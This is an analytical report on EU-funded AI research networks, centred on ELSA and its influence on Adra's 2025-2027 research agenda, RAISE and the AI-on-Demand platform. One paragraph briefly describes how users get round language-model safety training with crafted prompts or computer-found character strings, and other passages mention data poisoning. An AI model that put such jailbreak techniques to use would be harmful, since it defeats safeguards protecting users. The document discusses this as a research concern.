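In November 2025, the Commission launched a newer initiative, RAISE (the Resource for AI Science in Europe). It is a "virtual institute", a programme that links existing institutions, and covers both the use of AI in science and research on AI itself. In the press release *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe*, the Commission promised 75 million euros for new networks of excellence and doctoral networks. In June 2026, ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* still described RAISE as a pilot.

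Much of RAISE is for a different community. CORDIS's *Thematic Networks of Excellence for AI in Science (RAISE pilot) (RIA)* invites proposals for a network that applies AI to materials science. According to the slides *AI in Science RAISE 2026*, materials scientists rather than AI specialists should lead the network, and there are currently no plans for follow-up funding.

RAISE also has a project similar to VISION, called SCIANCE. It has 13 partners and will test a secretariat for AI in science and write a research agenda, according to its coordinator, the European Science Foundation (ESF). ESF is also a partner in ENFIELD, so there is some continuity of institutions and perhaps of people. In October 2026 RAISE launched a website, described in EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026), where scientists can find expertise, data and computing power. The website has a similar purpose to VISION's map, but it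 is for scientists who want to apply AI.

The closest successor to the networks is the "Science for AI" pilot, a single network of leading AI institutes. In CORDIS's *Apply AI*, the Commission asks the pilot to write a research agenda, run joint research and supervise PhD students across institutions, much as the networks of excellence did. It must also work with the existing networks and share its results through the AI-on-Demand platform. But the call requires institutes with their own legal structure and facilities, which favours large centres over scattered university groups. It also doesn't mention safety or security as a research theme.

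Ideal-ist's *Apply AI* records only four proposals for this grant, of which one was inadmissible and another ineligible. The other two passed the quality threshold, and the Commission chose one for the 17 million euros on offer, more than twice ELSA's EU grant. Ideal-ist does not name the winner and estimates that the grant agreement will follow in mid-December 2026. If the winning group includes ELSA's former members, they could continue some of their joint work there, though they would have to add the safety agenda themselves.

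## Adra, the shared research agendas and the AI-on-Demand platform

The 2021 call also required ELSA to have contact with the partnership between the Commission and Adra, whose members include both academics and companies. Five European associations founded Adra in May 2021, and it became the Commission's partner a month later. *Strategic Research, Innovation and Deployment Agenda 2025-2027* (Heintz, Belbachir and Curry, 2023) lists the founders as BDVA (data), CLAIRE and EurAI (AI in general), ELLIS (machine learning) and euRobotics.

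ELSA started more than a year later. Its formal route into Adra was through ELLIS and any of its own member institutions that belonged to Adra. ELSA's researchers could express their views this way, but ELLIS represents machine learning as a whole and had no particular reason to put safety first. CLAIRE, the association behind VISION, had the same standing in Adra as ELLIS.

The Commission also funded a support project, Adra-e, under the same 2021 call as ELSA. It is almost certainly the coordination action that applicants to ELSA's call were told to work with. CORDIS lists Adra-e's main results as an information service, a trust label for AI, a series of summits and workshops, and help with the SRIDA. The trust label was close to ELSA's work on certification, but the SRIDA mattered more because it gave researchers a chance to influence future calls.

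### ELSA's agenda and the joint agenda

*Facing the Grand Challenges of Secure and Safe AI*, a 52-page document dated 31 August 2023, sets out ELSA's own priorities. It covers the three grand challenges and adds seven principles for working on them. The first is to define threats before claiming to have solved them. Calling a model "robust" or "private" has no exact meaning until researchers specify what an attacker knows and can do. Cybersecurity specialists already work this way, and ELSA wanted machine-learning researchers to do the same.

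Another principle is MLTrustOps, a name coined from "MLOps", the usual term for the routine work of running machine-learning systems in practice. ELSA argued that security depends on the whole life of a system, from its design to its effects on people, so testing a finished model is not enough. The agenda also favours methods with guarantees and calls for research into trade-offs that no method can avoid.

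The joint research agenda came out slightly earlier, in July 2023. TAILOR and ELISE led the work, and AI4Media, HumanE-AI-Net, euROBIN and ELSA were co-authors. AI-on-Demand's *The Joint Strategic Research Agenda (SRA)* (2023), which announced it that September, described it as a complement to the agendas that the four older networks had already published. ELSA therefore helped write the joint agenda before finishing its own, though its researchers could have worked from drafts. The networks revised the joint agenda in 2024 and organised it around nine challenges.

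The joint agenda went beyond what ELSA's call required, but it is hard to judge how much ELSA contributed. ELSA is one of six names on the document, and TAILOR and ELISE probably did most of the editing.

### How Adra writes the SRIDA

The SRIDA for 2025 to 2027 is the fourth edition. A draft appeared in November 2023, a fuller text in February 2024 and a new draft in January 2026. It groups its recommendations under six "big tickets", or funding priorities, which include general-purpose AI, robots, AI for science, and tools that help companies comply with regulation.

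*Actionable recommendations and support for updating the SRIDA 2* (Linden, 2025) describes how Adra produces the agenda. Three editors, one each for AI, data and robotics, meet online every week. Adra's board appoints the lead editor and approves the text at key stages. Groups of outside experts comment on the drafts, and Adra's members help to set the priorities. The agenda is meant to "inspire" the work programme in which the Commission announces its calls, so the Commission is free to ignore the advice.

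Linden calls the process transparent and inclusive, but she belongs to the team that coordinates it, and the lead editor, Fredrik Heintz, reviewed her report. She does list conflicts of interest and fair representation among the challenges, and both are real concerns because many of the people who write the SRIDA work at institutions that compete for the funding.

### Who contributed

The January 2026 version names its editors, coordinators, advisers and contributors. The table shows which of them work at the institutions that coordinated the nine networks.

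| Network | Coordinating institution | People named in the SRIDA |
|---|---|---|
| AI4Media | CERTH | Yiannis Kompatsiaris |
| ELISE | Aalto University | Samuel Kaski |
| HumanE-AI-Net | DFKI | Paul Lukowicz, Philipp Slusallek |
| TAILOR | Linköping University | Fredrik Heintz (lead editor), Katerina Linden |
| euROBIN | DLR | Alin Olimpiu, Rebecca Schedl-Warpup |
| ELSA | CISPA | None |
| dAIEDGE | DFKI | Paul Lukowicz, Philipp Slusallek |
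| ELIAS | University of Trento | None |
| ENFIELD | NTNU | None |

Of the six networks that wrote the joint agenda, ELSA is the only one whose coordinating institution has nobody on the list. The size of the institutions might explain this. DFKI and DLR are large institutes with many reasons to be involved in Adra, and their staff may have contributed without thinking of the networks. ELSA's late start doesn't explain it, since euROBIN began only two months earlier and has two people on the list.

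Rita Cucchiara of the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, which belonged to ELSA, sat in the reference group that advised the editors. The group's members are listed only by name and employer, so she could equally have been representing ELLIS or her university.

### ELSA's influence on the text

The *Strategic Research, Innovation, and Deployment Agenda 2025-2027* (Heintz, Belbachir and Curry, 2026) is itself better evidence. The January 2026 version contains two clear traces of ELSA, both in the chapter on compliance. The chapter's survey of work on AI security cites ELSA's agenda by name and links to it, alongside material from NIST, the American standards institute, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

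Four pages later, they recommend a "systems view" of AI security that follows the whole life of a system "in an MLTrustOps fashion". The rest of the passage also closely matches ELSA's agenda. They start from threat modelling in cybersecurity, call for an interdisciplinary approach, and prefer methods with guarantees to testing and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). Many researchers hold one or two of these views, so one similar sentence would prove nothing. But MLTrustOps is ELSA's own term, and its use in the same passage as four of ELSA's principles is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

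Both traces are recent. The February 2024 version, *Strategic Research, Innovation, and Deployment Agenda 2025-2027* (Heintz, Belbachir and Curry, 2024), has a similar survey of existing work in its compliance chapter. It mentions TAILOR's research roadmap and its handbook on trustworthy AI, but not ELSA's agenda, published almost six months earlier. The chapter's lists of challenges and solutions also omit AI security, which had a section in each by January 2026.

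So somebody added ELSA's ideas between the two versions, and the most likely explanation is that someone from ELSA, or close to it, sent in text. We can't confirm this from the credits, because the list of contributors is the same in both versions. The editors probably never updated the credits, since the suggested citation in the 2026 document still reads "February 2024".

There is less evidence of the joint agenda's influence. In the chapter on technical foundations, a footnote to the research roadmap reads "See also" and links to the joint agenda on VISION's website. The editors obviously knew the agenda, especially with Heintz at Linköping, which coordinated TAILOR. But the footnote doesn't identify anything they took from it, and goals such as safety, robustness and explainability were common in European AI policy well before 2023.

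### Two views of general-purpose models

Safety for general-purpose models, such as those behind today's chatbots, is a useful test of how far the two agendas agree. ELSA finished its agenda nine months after the release of ChatGPT and treated large language models as a case study, not as a fourth grand challenge. The main concerns in the opening chapters are where the training data came from and whether developers collected it legally. ELSA also argues that foundation models can only be accountable if they are open source. Some safety researchers would disagree, since anyone who can download a model can also remove its safeguards.

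The 2026 SRIDA has a chapter on general-purpose AI that lists eight risks, including false statements, bias, copyright, energy use, and safety and robustness. On safety and robustness, Heintz and colleagues explain that developers use human feedback to stop models from producing harmful output, but users can get around this with carefully written prompts or by adding a string of characters, found by computer, that makes the model comply. ELSA's first grand challenge was about this sort of attack.

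Yet the chapter's roadmap has no goal for resisting such attacks. It sets targets for data management, transparency, factual accuracy, reasoning and efficiency, and leaves security to the compliance chapter, which companies will read to learn how to satisfy a regulator. Security seems to belong with the other research goals for these models, because nobody yet knows how to make a language model reliably resist manipulation. The chapter on technical foundations does better, listing adversarial attacks, data poisoning (tampering with training data) and model theft among its challenges.

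The two documents also differ on how much older work still applies. Heintz and colleagues write that a decade of research on trustworthy AI dealt with systems that make predictions, and that its results do not apply to generative AI. ELSA wanted to transfer as much as possible from cybersecurity. Both could be partly right, because specifying an attacker's abilities is as useful for a chatbot as for an image classifier, but a proof that small changes to an image won't change its label is of little help with open-ended text.

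Other similarities are weak evidence of influence. Both agendas call for models that comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as would almost any document written for the Commission. The SRIDA's compliance chapter also calls for research on systemic risks, including "cybersecurity capabilities and loss of control". The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is the more likely source of that passage because its wording is closer, although the subject sounds like ELSA's.

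### From priorities to money, and back again

For an idea in the SRIDA to lead to a grant, the Commission has to include it in a work programme and an applicant has to win the call. ELSA's ideas also reached the SRIDA late. The January 2026 version appeared 29 months after ELSA's agenda, when the first of the three years the SRIDA covers was already over. The field had changed in the meantime, and much of the SRIDA's account of general-purpose AI comes from a 2025 report on the models of 2024.

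The September 2020 edition of the SRIDA helped to decide the themes of the 2022 networks. ELLIS and CLAIRE were among the five associations that published it, and one of the winners in 2022 was ELIAS, a network built on ELLIS. ELLIS therefore helped to write the priorities and then benefited from a call that used them. This is less of a concern because ELIAS could also have qualified under the call's other theme, basic research on new methods, and because the SRIDA has many authors with competing interests. Still, the Commission was taking advice from groups it would later fund, and the 2026 edition acknowledges contributions from the Commission itself.

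ELSA gained nothing from that arrangement because its funding call had already set its subject. The SRIDA could matter to ELSA only for later work.

The 2026 SRIDA gives mixed advice on that question. Heintz and colleagues argue that Europe should keep building a "network of AI lighthouses", because research centres attract more talent under a shared name than each would alone. But they add that loose federations will probably never produce a large language model, since coordination makes them too slow and expensive. They mention "networks of excellence" directly only once, in a passage on robotics, where they criticise European networks so far as "broad-based, with little attempt to align" and recommend a tighter focus.

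Part of that criticism applies less to ELSA, which had a narrower subject than most of the other networks. The comment about federations is harder to dismiss, because a network of 26 institutions, each with its own projects, could study the weaknesses of large models but was unlikely to build one.

### What the networks put on the AI-on-Demand platform

The networks' other shared outlet was the AI-on-Demand platform, which they used for news. The announcement of the joint agenda appeared there with ELSA among its listed sources, though readers had to go to VISION's website for the agenda itself. dAIEDGE posted regular updates, one of which covered a conference in London, a trade fair for care services and its own call for applicants, all in a single month (dAIEDGE, 2025). Such posts help people follow a project, but researchers can't build on them as they could on a dataset or software. The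 number of tools each network uploaded, and how often other groups downloaded them, would be a much better measure of sharing than news posts.

ELSA's benchmarks were the most valuable thing it had to share. A benchmark is a fixed task with a common way of scoring, so groups can compare their methods fairly. ELSA planned benchmarks for all three grand challenges. For private collaborative learning, its agenda lists two kinds of evaluation. One checks formal guarantees of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the result. The other attacks the trained model to find out what information it leaks. Both are useful because a formal guarantee can be too loose to be useful on its own, and a failed attack may only mean that the attacker wasn't good enough.

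ELSA kept these benchmarks on its own site, and its agenda refers readers to that site. This made sense because the project needed control over its data and scoring. But in the 2021 call the Commission had asked for tests of progress within AI-on-Demand, and a separate site does not meet that request by itself. A catalogue entry on the platform would make the benchmarks easier to find. Full integration would also let people submit results through the platform and provide hosting that didn't depend on ELSA's grant.

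### Adra, the platform and ELSA in 2025 and 2026

Adra and the platform now work more closely together. In February 2025 they jointly organised Future-Ready, an event in Brussels. dAIEDGE ran a workshop there on making better use of resources in decentralised networks, and presented a panel with its conclusions on coordination between the networks of excellence. That August, AI-on-Demand's *AIoD and ADRA* (2025) described the relationship as a strategic partnership. The stated aims were to give people access to trusted resources, make EU-funded projects more visible and bring researchers together with companies and policymakers. The only concrete change the article reported was that Adra now appeared on the platform's homepage.

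The next edition took place on 16 April 2026. According to Adra's *Future Ready 2026*, the event was meant to present successful projects and look for links between them, and the Commission and HaDEA, an EU agency that manages research grants, helped organise it. ELSA gave a talk. Angelov probably made his slides on ELSA for this event, since they date from the same month. The event was a good opportunity to reach the people who decide on funding, but ELSA had four months of its grant left and was mostly there to report on finished work and look for successors.

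ELLIS will have a more lasting presence, with an office in a shared building in Brussels that Adra co-founded and that is due to open in early 2027. ELSA's former members will still be able to reach Adra through ELLIS, but they will no longer have a project of their own to represent.
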